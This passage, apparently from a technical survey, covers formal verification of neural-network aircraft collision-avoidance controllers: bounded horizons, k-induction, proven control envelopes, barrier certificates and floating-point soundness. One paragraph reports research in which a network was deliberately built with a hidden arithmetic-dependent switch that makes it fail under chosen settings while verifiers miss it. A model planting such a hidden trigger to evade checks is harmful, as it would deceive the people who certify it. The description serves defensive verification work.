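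Aircraft positions and speeds are real numbers, so a model of an encounter has infinitely many states. Frohn and Giesl (2025), in *Infinite State Model Checking by Learning Transitive Relations*, give an example of an infinite-state system whose diameter is infinite. A variable starts at 0 and grows by 1 at each step, so reaching the value $k$ takes $k$ steps, and no fixed number of steps is enough to reach every value.

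The invented controller from the encoding example has the same problem. Above 200 ft its ReLU outputs zero, but a favourable disturbance can still add 1 ft every second. The separation can first reach 1,000 ft at step 827 and 2,000 ft at step 1,827, and larger separations take more steps, without limit. A ceiling on altitude would not necessarily help, because a bounded quantity can keep taking new values. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and halves every second stays between 0 and 1 but never repeats a value.

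Five 32-bit controller inputs have about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible combinations, a finite number because computers round, but far too large to use as a horizon. The aircraft also move continuously, so rounding the inputs does not make the whole system finite.

In a sense every safety requirement still has a threshold, since the smallest one is 0 if the requirement holds and the length of a shortest counterexample if it doesn't. But no algorithm can find a threshold for every piecewise-linear neural closed loop, because a bounded check to that depth would then decide whether the loop is safe for all time, and that problem is undecidable. Thresholds can be found for some special classes of system. *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) treats models that only add numbers and take maxima. Many of these settle into a repeating pattern, and the threshold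 is then at most the settling time plus the length of one repetition. No comparable bound is available for a turning aircraft that follows a network's advisories.

### The argument that an encounter ends

The best argument for a fixed horizon is geometric. Two aircraft can have an NMAC only while they are within 500 ft of each other horizontally. If they are certain to converge and separate within a known time, and do not return, checking up to that time covers the whole encounter.

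In Clavière and colleagues' model, an encounter ends when the intruder leaves the 8,000 ft circle that it entered at the start. They expected this to happen within 20 seconds, but their procedure does not assume it. The procedure returns "safe" only if no path reaches a collision and every path has left the circle within the horizon. If 20 seconds is too short, the proof fails, which is better than a false "safe" result.

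The argument holds only if the closing speed has a lower limit, the aircraft do not turn back, there is only one intruder, and the check covers every state in which an encounter can begin.

The closing speed matters most. The table assumes straight flight on a course through the ownship's position.

| Closing speed | Encounter | From 8,000 ft away until past the NMAC radius | Time within the NMAC radius |
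|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 ft/s | Head-on at 700 and 600 ft/s | 6.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 100 ft/s | Overtaking at 700 and 600 ft/s | 85 s | 10 s |
| 15 ft/s | Overtaking at 200 and 185 ft/s | 567 s | 67 s |
| 0 | Same speed and course | No limit | No limit |

A horizon of 20 seconds is more than long enough for the first row and far too short for the others. Clavière and colleagues include only intruders whose heading points into the circle, which appears to leave out a slower aircraft ahead that the ownship is catching up with. This restricted set still contains slow encounters. For example, an intruder that starts directly to the left, on a course converging with the ownship's by 10 degrees, would stay inside the circle for about 73 seconds if neither aircraft turned. Some of the 9.7% of starting states that they could not prove safe may therefore be encounters that had not finished.

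Julian and Kochenderfer address the last row. After the 40-second VerticalCAS countdown ends, the intruder could fly alongside at the same speed, so vertical separation may have to last indefinitely. They therefore kept computing until the set of reachable states stopped changing, so their result rests on an invariant rather than a fixed horizon. This took another 29 seconds for VerticalCAS and 115 seconds for HorizontalCAS. The guaranteed vertical separation rose from 390 ft at the end of the countdown to 530 ft. A check that stopped at the end of the countdown would have given the right answer, but confirming that required the further computation.

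### Turning back and meeting other traffic

A lower limit on closing speed must hold throughout the encounter, and the controller's own advisories can break it. Aircraft flying at 700 and 600 ft/s on crossing courses at right angles have a relative speed of 922 ft/s. If the ownship turns 90 degrees onto the intruder's course, which takes 30 seconds at 3 degrees per second, the relative speed falls to 100 ft/s and the crossing becomes a slow overtaking. Slow encounters leave time for many reversals, each of which can undo the separation gained by the previous turn.

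An aircraft in a holding pattern or a drone on a survey may pass the same traffic several times. At 3 degrees per second, a full turn takes two minutes. An engineer can treat each return as a new encounter only if the check covers every state in which that encounter might begin. Clavière and colleagues start each encounter with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory. If an intruder leaves the circle and quickly re-enters, the ownship might still be in a strong turn, which is not among those starting states. Allowing all five previous advisories would raise the number of starting boxes from 198,764 to almost a million. If each box took as long as before, the 12-day computation would take two months.

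With several intruders, an encounter may have no clear end. If each encounter lasts 85 seconds and a new aircraft arrives every minute, the system is never free of traffic. Additional intruders also change the advisories, because ACAS X uses the scores for all the intruders to choose one manoeuvre. Julian and Kochenderfer observe that the ownship may have to move closer to one aircraft while avoiding another. Its encounter with the aircraft it approached then starts from a position that a check with one intruder might never produce. Running that check for longer does not fix this, because its model still has only one intruder.

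### A failure at step 49

The invented example shows how a defect can hide beyond a horizon that looks ample. As before, the vertical separation $h$ starts between 0 and 50 ft, and the disturbance $d$ lies between −1 and 1 ft. To avoid needless climbing, the designer adds a rule that switches the climb command off for good once $h$ reaches 140 ft. The aircraft lose horizontal separation at step 8, so the requirement is that $h$ be at least 100 ft from step 8 onward. While $h$ is below 200 ft, the motion is

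$$h_{t+1}=\begin{cases}0.9\,h_t+20+d_t & \text{climb command on}\\ h_t+d_t & \text{climb command off}\end{cases}$$

The highest possible separation is 133.5 ft at step 7 and 141.1 ft at step 8, so the command cannot go off before step 8. It can go off at exactly 140 ft then. For example, $h$ starts at 50 ft, the disturbance is +1 for seven steps, and a disturbance of about −0.125 at the eighth gives $0.9 \times 133.47 + 20 - 0.125 = 140$. From there, a disturbance of −1 every second gives

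$$h_{8+n}=140-n,\qquad h_{48}=100,\qquad h_{49}=99$$

No run fails sooner. Runs in which the command is still on have at least 108.2 ft from step 8, and runs that switch off later or higher have farther to fall. The requirement therefore holds through step 48 and first fails at step 49. (A mixed-integer solver that counts exactly 100 ft as a violation would report step 48.)

| Step | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 48 | 49 |
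|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest $h$ (ft) | 108.2 | 123.8 | 136.0 | 128.0 | 118.0 | 108.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

A 40-step check passes this controller with 8 ft to spare, but the minimum margin at each step falls by a foot every second from step 12 onward. An engineer who sees only the word "safe" would not know that the margin is shrinking.

Whether the defect could cause an NMAC depends on the closing speed. Crossing the 1,000 ft width of the NMAC region takes more than 40 seconds only if the aircraft close at less than 25 ft/s, or about 15 knots. At higher speeds they have separated horizontally by step 48, and the defect does no harm. The 40-step check covers only 32 seconds after step 8, which is enough if the closing speed is at least 31.25 ft/s, so relying on it requires an assumption about traffic.

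Frohn and Giesl's algorithm can reach such late failures in fewer steps. It looks for loops and adds a single step that stands for any number of repetitions. In their one-line example, a step that adds any positive whole number reduces the infinite diameter to 1. Applied by hand to the invented controller, the method would add a step in which $h$ changes by anything from $-n$ to $n$ ft after $n$ seconds with the climb command off. The failure then appears at step 9. Adding steps cannot hide a violation, though it can create false ones. The published version finds these steps for whole-number arithmetic, and a single step this simple is unlikely to summarize many passes through a network with 300 ReLUs.

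### Controllers with memory

The invented controller fails late because it has memory. At 120 ft it may be commanding a climb or may have stopped commanding one, depending on what happened earlier. Without the new rule, it would move the aircraft apart again whenever $h$ drifted down.

Real systems also depend on past advisories. The ACAS X networks take the previous advisory into account, and a model of pilot delay needs a longer history. For a three-second delay, Julian and Kochenderfer track the last three advisories. VerticalCAS has nine advisories, so each cell could have up to 729 sequences. Their rule against a second reversal also requires a count of reversals, and an engineer who adopts the rule must specify when that count resets. If it never resets, the aircraft could enter its next encounter with its only reversal already used. A check that starts every encounter with a count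 of zero would miss this, however long its horizon.

### Where the check starts

A check that starts at encounter entry tests whether the controller can handle an intruder that its sensors detect at the expected range. This keeps the start set small and realistic. But the check relies on the sensors and on everything that happened before entry, so it doesn't cover an intruder that appears late, a track that drops out and returns, or a system that a pilot switches on mid-encounter.

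The check can instead start from every state in the operational design domain, with every possible content of the controller's memory. It then doesn't require an account of how the aircraft reached its starting state, and it can find defects much sooner. In the invented example, the state with $h = 100$ ft and the climb command off satisfies the requirement, but the system can violate it one second later. A one-step check from all permitted states finds this defect immediately, while a check from entry finds it only at step 49. Starting from every safe state is also the idea behind k-induction.

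But the larger set contains states from which no controller could prevent an NMAC. For example, an intruder 600 ft ahead and closing at 1,300 ft/s reaches the NMAC radius in less than a tenth of a second. The set may also contain states that never occur in flight, which produce false alarms. The engineer must remove the states where an NMAC is unavoidable and justify each removal. Otherwise, a poor controller could pass because its failures were excluded.

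Julian and Kochenderfer show how sensitive the result is to the choice of start set. For HorizontalCAS, they excluded intruders that start inside a circle reaching 2,000 ft behind the ownship, and checked all the others. They proved safety when the circle reached 11,600 ft ahead of the ownship, but when it reached only 10,000 ft ahead, an NMAC remained reachable in their over-approximation.

Irfan and colleagues first checked ACAS sXu from every gridded state 100 seconds before the aircraft reached the same altitude. They then repeated the check from a smaller set of starting states, all with the intruder at maximum range and already at the same altitude.

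| Variation in both aircraft's turn rates | Proved separation, all states 100 s before | Proved separation, same altitude at maximum range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 ft | 2,601 ft |
| 0.1°/s | 819 ft | 2,545 ft |
| 0.2°/s | 475 ft (not proved safe) | 2,438 ft |
| 0.5°/s | – | 820 ft |

The networks pass with a variation of 0.5 degrees per second from one start set and fail with 0.2 from the other. Irfan and colleagues suggest that intruders starting above or below are hard for the method to handle, so the lower numbers may partly reflect over-approximation. Whatever the cause, the result depends on the start set, so a claim that the networks are "proved safe" means little without it.

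### Recording the horizon

DO-333 requires an applicant to justify assumptions, including the horizon and the start set. A useful record for the 40-step check of the invented controller might read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Horizon | 40 steps of 1 second |
| End of the encounter | The aircraft regain 500 ft of horizontal separation |
| Why it ends in time | Closing speed of at least 31.25 ft/s after step 8; neither aircraft turns back |
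| Evidence for that limit | Recorded traffic or aircraft performance data |
| Start set | $h$ from 0 to 50 ft, one intruder |
| Controller memory at the start | Climb command on |
| Smallest margin | 8 ft at step 40, falling by 1 ft per second |
| Encounters that last longer | Not covered |

The entry for the smallest margin shows that the margin is still shrinking at the horizon. That is a reason to run the check for longer, so a reviewer should not accept it yet.

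The aircraft could also enforce the limit in flight by adding a timer to the monitor that Clavière and colleagues propose for unproved starting states. If the intruder were still within 500 ft horizontally 32 seconds after the aircraft lost separation, the proof would no longer cover the encounter, and the monitor would take over.

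## How can safety be proved for all time?

Proofs of safety for all time normally use an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. If the set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system is always safe. A solver can check a proposed set by examining a single step of the system. Finding a suitable set is much harder, and methods differ mainly in how they obtain one.

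### Induction over several steps

The simplest candidate is the requirement itself. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, showed how to extend a bounded check into a proof for all time with one further query. Engineers now call the method k-induction. Its base case is an ordinary bounded check that the first $k$ states of every run are safe. Its step case starts from any state at all, whether or not the system can reach it, and looks for $k$ safe states in a row followed by an unsafe one:

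$$\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1}\big(p(s_i)\wedge T(s_i,s_{i+1})\big)\;\wedge\;\neg p(s_k)$$

If no such sequence exists, any $k$ consecutive safe states are followed by another safe state. The base case shows that the first $k$ states are safe, so by induction every later state is safe too.

Induction with $k = 1$ is enough to prove the invented controller safe once the designer removes its defect. Suppose the climb command is now off only while $h$ is at least 140 ft, rather than permanently. The separation must still be at least 100 ft from step 8 onward. An eight-step bounded check proves the base case by showing that the lowest possible separation at step 8 is 108.2 ft. For the step case, the solver considers every $h$ of at least 100 ft. If $h$ is between 100 and 140 ft, the next value is at least $0.9 \times 100 + 20 - 1 = 109$ ft. If $h$ is 140 ft or more, the next value is at least 139 ft.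 The set "$h$ at least 100 ft" is therefore an invariant, so the controller is safe for all time, which a bounded check alone could not prove at any finite horizon.

With the permanent switch-off, the step case fails for every $k$. The solver can always start with the command off and $h = 99 + k$, and let the disturbance remove 1 ft each second. This produces $k$ safe states, the last at 100 ft, followed by an unsafe state at 99 ft. The proof should fail, because this controller does violate the requirement at step 49.

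### Failures on states that never occur

The step case can also fail for a safe controller. For example, if the repaired controller's command responds one second late, it is off exactly when $h$ was at least 140 ft a second earlier. With $k = 1$, the solver can pick a state with $h = 100$ ft and the command off, and the next value is 99 ft. The system can never be in that state, because if the command is off, $h$ was at least 140 ft one second ago and is at least 139 ft now.

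Raising $k$ to 2 removes the problem, because the solver must then also find a state that leads to the impossible one, and none exists. Alternatively, the engineer can strengthen the requirement. In *Bounded Model Checking and Induction*, de Moura, Rueß and Sorea extend k-induction to systems with infinitely many states and derive stronger invariants from failed proofs. Here the failed proof shows that a violation can follow only if the command is off and $h$ is below 101 ft. Adding the requirement that this combination never occurs makes the proof succeed with $k = 1$. The derivation relies on quantifier elimination, which rewrites "some next state is unsafe" as a condition on the present state alone and can require a lot of computation.

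Sometimes no $k$ is large enough. Suppose the repaired controller, without the delay, also has a maintenance setting that disables the climb command, and only a technician on the ground can switch it on. The solver can start with the setting on and $h = 99 + k$, and the slow descent to 99 ft follows as before. Using each failure to strengthen the requirement doesn't help either, because this excludes separations below 101 ft with the setting on, then those below 102 ft, and so on without end. The engineer has to add the fact that the setting is off in flight, which is true at the start and which no step changes. The proof then succeeds at $k = 1$.

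The solver's output is almost the same for the maintenance setting and the permanent switch-off, a long descent with the climb command off in both cases. Only the descent after the permanent switch-off can happen in flight, but the step case alone is not enough to tell the two descents apart.

Sheeran and colleagues addressed a related problem in digital circuits, where an unreachable loop of safe states can supply a safe run of any length. They required all the states in the step case to differ, which is the same loop-free condition that gives finite systems a completeness threshold. This requirement doesn't help with the descents above because they never repeat a value of $h$.

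The circuits that Sheeran and colleagues verified were much simpler than a neural closed loop, but some were large. They verified a 1,000-bit counter in 44 seconds with $k = 3$, although only 2,000 of its $2^{1000}$ states are reachable. An 11-bit counter with three extra delay stages needed $k = 11$ and almost nine minutes. Overall, they needed less depth than they had expected. k-induction has worked less well on software. *Boosting k‑Induction with Continuously‑Refined Invariants* reports that k-induction works on programs only with the help of additional invariants, so its method runs an automatic invariant generator alongside k-induction.

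For collision avoidance, the invariant must contain only states from which the ownship can still avoid an NMAC. "No NMAC" is a poor candidate because it also includes states in which an NMAC is already unavoidable.

### A network inside a proven envelope

For some manoeuvres, people have already worked out that smaller set and proved it correct. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reuse such proofs for neural networks. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Its safety statements have the form

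$$\varphi \rightarrow \big[(\mathrm{control};\,\mathrm{motion})^{*}\big]\,\psi$$

which means that if $\varphi$ holds at the start, $\psi$ holds however many times the controller acts and the aircraft moves. The controller in this statement can be a control envelope, a rule that permits several actions in each state. Engineers prove the envelope safe with a theorem prover, using an invariant.

For the invented controller, let $u$ be the height in feet that the climb command adds in one second. An envelope could permit any $u$ for which $h + u$ is at least 101 ft, because even the worst disturbance then leaves 100 ft. The remaining question is whether the network ever chooses an action outside the envelope. If $J(s)$ means that state $s$ is in the invariant, $C(s,a)$ means that the envelope permits action $a$ there, and $N(s)$ is the network's choice, a solver looks for a state where

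$$J(s)\;\wedge\;\neg\, C\big(s, N(s)\big)$$

If the solver finds no counterexample, every choice the network makes inside the invariant is one the envelope permits, so the envelope's proof also applies to the network. The query contains only one copy of the network. It contains no equations of motion because the envelope's proof already covers the motion, including the moments between decisions that a once-a-second check leaves out.

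Since $J$ and $C$ usually contain curves, Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight pieces and pass the looser linear problem to a network verification tool. When the tool finds a counterexample, they identify the region around it in which the same ReLUs are active. The network is linear there, so an exact solver can check the original curved constraints using only the network's few inputs as variables. This check removes false alarms, which are counterexamples that satisfy the looser problem but not the original one. They also group the queries by input region, which reduced a theoretical 39 trillion cases for the collision-avoidance networks to about 19,000.

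They applied the method to VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs each, using an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe for ACAS X. The intruder flew level, and the check covered times of 6 to 40 seconds before a possible NMAC, relative altitudes up to 8,000 ft, and ownship vertical speeds up to 100 ft/s. Each row of the table is for the network that runs after one previous advisory.

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | Time to the first one |
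|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
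| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

In one counterexample, the system has told the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, and the network then switches the advisory to a descent of at least 1,500 ft/min. An NMAC follows six seconds later. It was avoidable, because the envelope always leaves at least one safe choice.

Proving two of the eight networks safe does not prove the controller safe, because the system changes networks whenever the advisory changes. An encounter that begins with "do not climb" may soon depend on one of the six unsafe networks. The two proofs also do not extend to intruders that climb or descend, for which a partial search found counterexamples. The check also excludes "clear of conflict", the advisory that accounted for most of the counterexamples Julian and colleagues found.

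These results may be compatible with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VerticalCAS is safe against level intruders when the pilot responds as expected. Julian and Kochenderfer checked only the states that an encounter can reach, plus some that over-approximation adds. Teuber and colleagues checked every state in the envelope's invariant, so some of the unsafe states they found may never occur in flight. The step case of k-induction has the same weakness, and the same remedy might work here. An engineer could intersect the invariant with Julian and Kochenderfer's reachable set and check only the states in both, provided that both models treat the pilot the same way.

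The method works only if someone has already proved an envelope. ACAS X has one, but a new type of aircraft or manoeuvre may not. A more basic obstacle, according to Teuber and colleagues, is that few existing networks are safe for all time, so the method can prove few of them safe. The controller they trained to steer an airship in gusty wind performed very well on average, but the check proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space.

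### Calculating the states that matter

An engineer who has no ready-made envelope can sometimes calculate one. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, does this for a simplified two-dimensional game. Two aircraft fly towards each other at the same constant horizontal speed, and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every time step. The intruder tries to hit the ownship, but its maximum acceleration is only three-quarters of the ownship's.

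The team worked out the states from which the ownship can still escape the worst possible intruder. In most of those states, escape remains possible after any action. In the rest, the critical states, only some actions keep it possible. A controller that chooses one of those actions in every critical state never gets trapped, so the solver only has to check the critical states. This is again a proof by induction with $k = 1$.

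The saving was large because only 185,000 of the 23.2 million small cubes covering relative altitude, relative vertical speed and time to horizontal conflict were critical, or 0.8%. The network had two hidden layers of 16 units and was trained by reinforcement learning. The solver proved it safe in only 21,400 of the critical cubes, about 12%, and found a counterexample in over 90% of the rest. Some of these failures may involve actions that were barely adequate, because the team made the test stricter by replacing the curved boundaries of the critical region with constant values in each cube.

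In a random sample of encounters, only 9.9% entered a critical cube, which Genin and colleagues consider encouraging. This is limited reassurance for a last layer of protection, which is meant to work in exactly that 9.9%. The experiment does show that the check is feasible for a small network. However, calculating the critical region relied on the game's simple rules and would be much harder with turns, delayed pilot responses or several intruders.

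### Certificates that a second network learns

A barrier certificate describes an invariant with a function $B$ that meets three conditions:

$$B(s)\le 0 \ \text{ at every start},\qquad B(s)>0 \ \text{ if } s \text{ is unsafe},\qquad B(s)\le 0 \Rightarrow B(s')\le 0$$

where $s'$ is any state that can follow $s$. The system starts where $B$ is at most zero and can never cross into the unsafe region, where $B$ is positive. For the repaired controller, counting from step 8, $B(h) = 100 - h$ is enough. A Lyapunov function is similar but stronger. It is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases at each step, which proves that the system settles at the target. This suits a docking spacecraft better than two aircraft that only need to miss each other.

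For a complicated system, nobody can guess $B$, so researchers train a second neural network to represent it. A solver then looks for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If it finds one, researchers usually add that state to the training data and train again. Training alone doesn't prove that the certificate is valid, because a certificate that holds at a million sampled states may fail between them. It is proved only if the solver finds no counterexample, and some published work omits this check.

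The check also limits how far the method scales, because the solver now has to handle two networks at once. In continuous time, the third condition concerns how fast $B$ changes as the aircraft moves. That rate is the slope of one network multiplied by a motion that depends on the other. Teuber and colleagues report that verified certificates for continuous time had covered only linear controllers with a single layer, and that comparable work on safety for all time had not gone beyond about 30 units. A VerticalCAS network has nine times as many. Their paper dates from 2024 and promotes a rival method, but *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) still describes certificates as often challenging to compute.

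### Searching for an invariant automatically

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents a method that needs neither a hand-written envelope nor a trained certificate. It handles controllers with memory, in particular recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers from one step to the next. It checks requirements written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about whole runs, such as "the pole always stays upright" or "the pendulum eventually points up". Checking such statements without a time limit is undecidable, as it was for simpler controllers, so the search sometimes ends without an answer.

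For "always" requirements, the search works from two directions at once. One part starts from the initial states and computes which states the system can reach after one step, two steps and so on. If the newest set lies within the earlier ones, the system can reach no new states, and the earlier sets together form an invariant. Julian and Kochenderfer did much the same when they ran their computation until the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

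The other part starts from all possible states and computes where the system can be after one step, two steps and so on. If every state it can reach after some number of steps is safe, the requirement holds from that step on. The repaired controller shows why it helps to have both parts. The forward search never finishes, because the highest possible separation keeps growing by 1 ft each second. But starting from every $h$ of at least 0 ft, the separation must be at least 19 ft after one step, 36.1 ft after two and 108.2 ft after eight. Every state from step 8 onward comes eight steps after an earlier one, so the separation is at least 108.2 ft from then on.

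To check a requirement that something eventually happens, the solver needs a different search. It looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached its goal. Such a run can repeat the same loop forever, so a finite number of steps is enough to establish an infinite counterexample. Finding a loop cannot prove an "always" requirement, because one safe loop does not show that the other runs are safe.

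Hosseini and colleagues tested the invariant search on the standard control problem of moving a cart left or right to balance a pole. They proved that a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced indefinitely, and each check took less than 12 seconds. With all 32 units in one layer, two of the four checks ran out of time after 10,000 seconds without getting beyond nine steps. The difficulty therefore depends less on the number of units than on how quickly the controller brings the pole back towards the centre.

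These proofs concern piecewise-linear approximations of the curved motion in the test problems. The team also checked groups of two and four agents that must spread out without colliding, but only for up to nine steps. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. None of the tests involved aircraft.

### Working backwards from the collision

FABRIC follows the system forwards from its starting states for most of the horizon, and backwards from the unsafe states for the last few steps. The system is safe for the whole horizon if no state found going forwards is unsafe, and none at the last forward step could lead to an unsafe state in the remaining steps. This guarantee is still bounded, and covers 10 to 50 steps in the published tests.

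The backward sets are still relevant to proofs for all time. If going back one more step added no new states, no state outside the set could lead to a violation, and the states outside it would form an invariant. FABRIC goes back only two to five steps because each step takes a lot of computation. Many different inputs can lead a network to the same output, so the solver has to begin with the whole operating domain, where its bounds are loose. Akinwande and colleagues compute a box that contains all possible earlier states, use that box as a smaller domain, and repeat until the box hardly shrinks. On a model of aircraft attitude, this gave a set more than 2,900 times smaller than an existing tool's.

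| Test, with the largest network | Horizon | Forward only | FABRIC, avoiding the unsafe set | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 20 steps, 2 s | 3.3 s | 8.9 s | 16.7 s |
| Simplified car, 1,000 hidden units | 50 steps, 10 s | 2,928 s | 409 s | 385 s |
| Aircraft attitude, 384 hidden units | 10 steps, 1 s | 7,223 s | 4,182 s | 10,659 s |

The forward-only time covers both requirements, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. With both runs counted, FABRIC was faster for the car and slower for the other two. The attitude test, with six state variables and curved motion, most closely resembles flight, and even its faster run took over an hour to cover one second. Akinwande and colleagues divided the steps between forward and backward by hand, and a better division might shorten these times.

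### What bounded search still contributes

If a controller is unsafe, an engineer may spend weeks looking for an invariant before realising that none exists. The permanent switch-off would cause this, because its step case fails in the same way as that of the safe controller with a maintenance setting. A bounded search to step 49 finds the violation and ends the attempt. Searches for violations are also often much faster than proofs. Hosseini and colleagues refuted their weakest pole-balancing controller in under three seconds for every angle limit they tried. It therefore makes sense to run a bounded search first and attempt a proof only if the search finds nothing.

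The same search can help explain a failed step case. The engineer takes the first state in the failing sequence and uses the solver to check whether the system can reach it from a real starting state. If it can, the violation is real and the controller needs repair. If the solver finds no route within the horizon, the state may be unreachable, and the engineer can look for an invariant that excludes it.

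Bounded search also supplies the base case, which matters most when a system starts outside its invariant. The invented aircraft begin 0 to 50 ft apart, but the invariant requires 100 ft. The eight-step check proves that every run has entered the invariant by the time the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and induction covers every later step. An applicant could divide a real encounter the same way, using a bounded check from first detection until the aircraft enter a region covered by a separate proof.

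## Does a proof about the network hold for the code on the aircraft?

The proofs described so far are about a network that adds and multiplies real numbers exactly. The avionics computer runs a program that rounds almost every result, or that stores the weights as small whole numbers to save memory. A proof applies to that program only if the applicant can show that these differences do not invalidate the proven property. The applicant also needs a reason to trust the solver, because a solver with a bug can report "safe" for an unsafe controller.

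### When rounding changes the answer

Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. This format cannot represent every whole number above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴. A computer that works out 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gets 0, but one that does the subtraction first gets 1. The files used to exchange trained networks do not always fix the order of the additions, so two correct programs can compute different scores from the same file.

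Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such differences can make a proof fail to hold for the running program. They used MIPVerify, a verifier built on the Gurobi optimiser, to prove that two image classifiers would not change their answer when an image changed slightly. For each proven image, they reduced the brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove the property. They then took the allowed change that brought the classifier closest to a wrong answer, and altered it at random by less than a millionth. They tried 64 images on each of five standard implementations of the same arithmetic. In 82 of the 320 cases, the running program misclassified an altered image, although MIPVerify had proved that it would not. Failures ranged from eight of 64 cases on one implementation to 32 on another, which allows larger rounding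 errors to gain speed.

Jia and Rinard looked for these failures at the limit of what MIPVerify could prove, so their numbers don't measure how often rounding matters in ordinary use. For a collision-avoidance network, the comparable case is a state where two advisories have almost equal scores. Aircraft pass through such states whenever the best advisory changes. Usually either advisory would be acceptable, but the proof may cover only one.

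A network can also be designed to behave quite differently on another computer. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a unit that computes sums like the one above. The unit's output depended on the precision or the order of the additions, and the network used it to give wrong answers under a chosen setting. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Another failed on a graphics processor when given one image at a time, but worked when given ten at a time.

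Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, and all missed both the precision switch and the hardest of three switches based on order. An avionics supplier has no reason to plant such a switch, so the finding mainly matters for networks from outside sources. But the underlying mathematical result applies to every network. A verifier that correctly bounds the exact output does not necessarily bound the output that the aircraft computes. Simple interval bounds do cover the computed output if the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding as the aircraft. These are much easier to match for avionics software that runs on one processor in a fixed order than for software on a graphics processor.

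### Including the error in the proof

An engineer can include rounding in the closed-loop model. If every score computed on the aircraft is within $\varepsilon$ of the exact score, the winning advisory's exact score is at most $2\varepsilon$ below any other. The selection rule from the network encoding then becomes

$$y_i \ge y_j - 2\varepsilon - M(1-a_i)$$

When two scores are this close, the solver may choose either advisory, so a proof covers whichever one the aircraft issues. Allowing either choice may also produce false alarms.

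Jia and Rinard warn that simply choosing a slightly larger tolerance gives no guarantee, so $\varepsilon$ needs a proof of its own. Numerical analysts have a standard bound for a weighted sum of $n$ terms that the program computes directly:

$$|\hat z - z| \le \frac{nu}{1-nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i x_i|$$

Here $\hat z$ is the computed sum, $z$ is the exact sum, and $u = 2^{-24}$ is the largest relative error of one 32-bit operation. The bound holds for any order of additions, provided no number becomes too large or too small for the format. A unit with 50 inputs and a constant has $n = 51$. If the absolute values of its terms add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.0003. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the bound allows an error of about 6, which covers both possible answers. The engineer must then carry the errors through the later layers, where the weights may enlarge them.

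Quantisation, which stores weights and intermediate values as small whole numbers, avoids much of this difficulty because sums of whole numbers are exact in any order unless they overflow. But the quantised network is a different function from the original, so the engineer must either verify it directly or bound how far its outputs differ from the original's. *QEBVerif* (2022) computes such bounds and was tested on 180 quantised networks, made from the 45 ACAS Xu networks at 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits. However, it calculates with 32-bit floating-point numbers, so an applicant would still have to justify its rounding.

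*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding the inputs to the ACAS Xu networks to a grid before the network runs, which leaves a finite number of possible inputs. The engineer can then run the real program on the real processor for every one of them and record the advisory. The recorded advisories are exact because they already include the effects of all the rounding. A grid of 120 million points, the number in the thinned ACAS Xu table, would take about 33 hours at an assumed 1,000 evaluations per second.

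Bak and Tran, who round the state similarly, note that the resulting system behaves like a large lookup table. They consider this attractive for certification because the method works for a network of any size or type. Rounding usually makes the controller perform slightly worse. The recorded advisories also cover only single decisions, so the engineer still has to combine them with the aircraft's motion to check a whole encounter.

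### Checking the C code itself

CBMC and ESBMC apply bounded model checking to C programs. They unroll loops, make a new copy of each variable whenever its value changes, and translate every operation into constraints on individual bits. A floating-point addition therefore includes the same rounding the processor performs. The engineer lets the inputs take any value in a given range and states what must be true of the outputs.

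*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that an analysis assuming exact arithmetic would miss. The function $x/(1+|x|)$ takes less computation than the S-shaped sigmoid function it replaces, and in exact arithmetic it never decreases as $x$ grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, its output falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 by about 0.000003. A tool that models the arithmetic bit by bit can find this pair of inputs.

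These tools can also check for overflow and for reads or writes outside an array, faults that could easily affect an advisory. Suppose an overflow turns all the scores into NaN ("not a number"), a value for which every greater-than or less-than comparison is false. A routine that starts with the first advisory and switches only when it finds a better score would keep the first advisory. If that advisory is "clear of conflict", the system would issue no alert.

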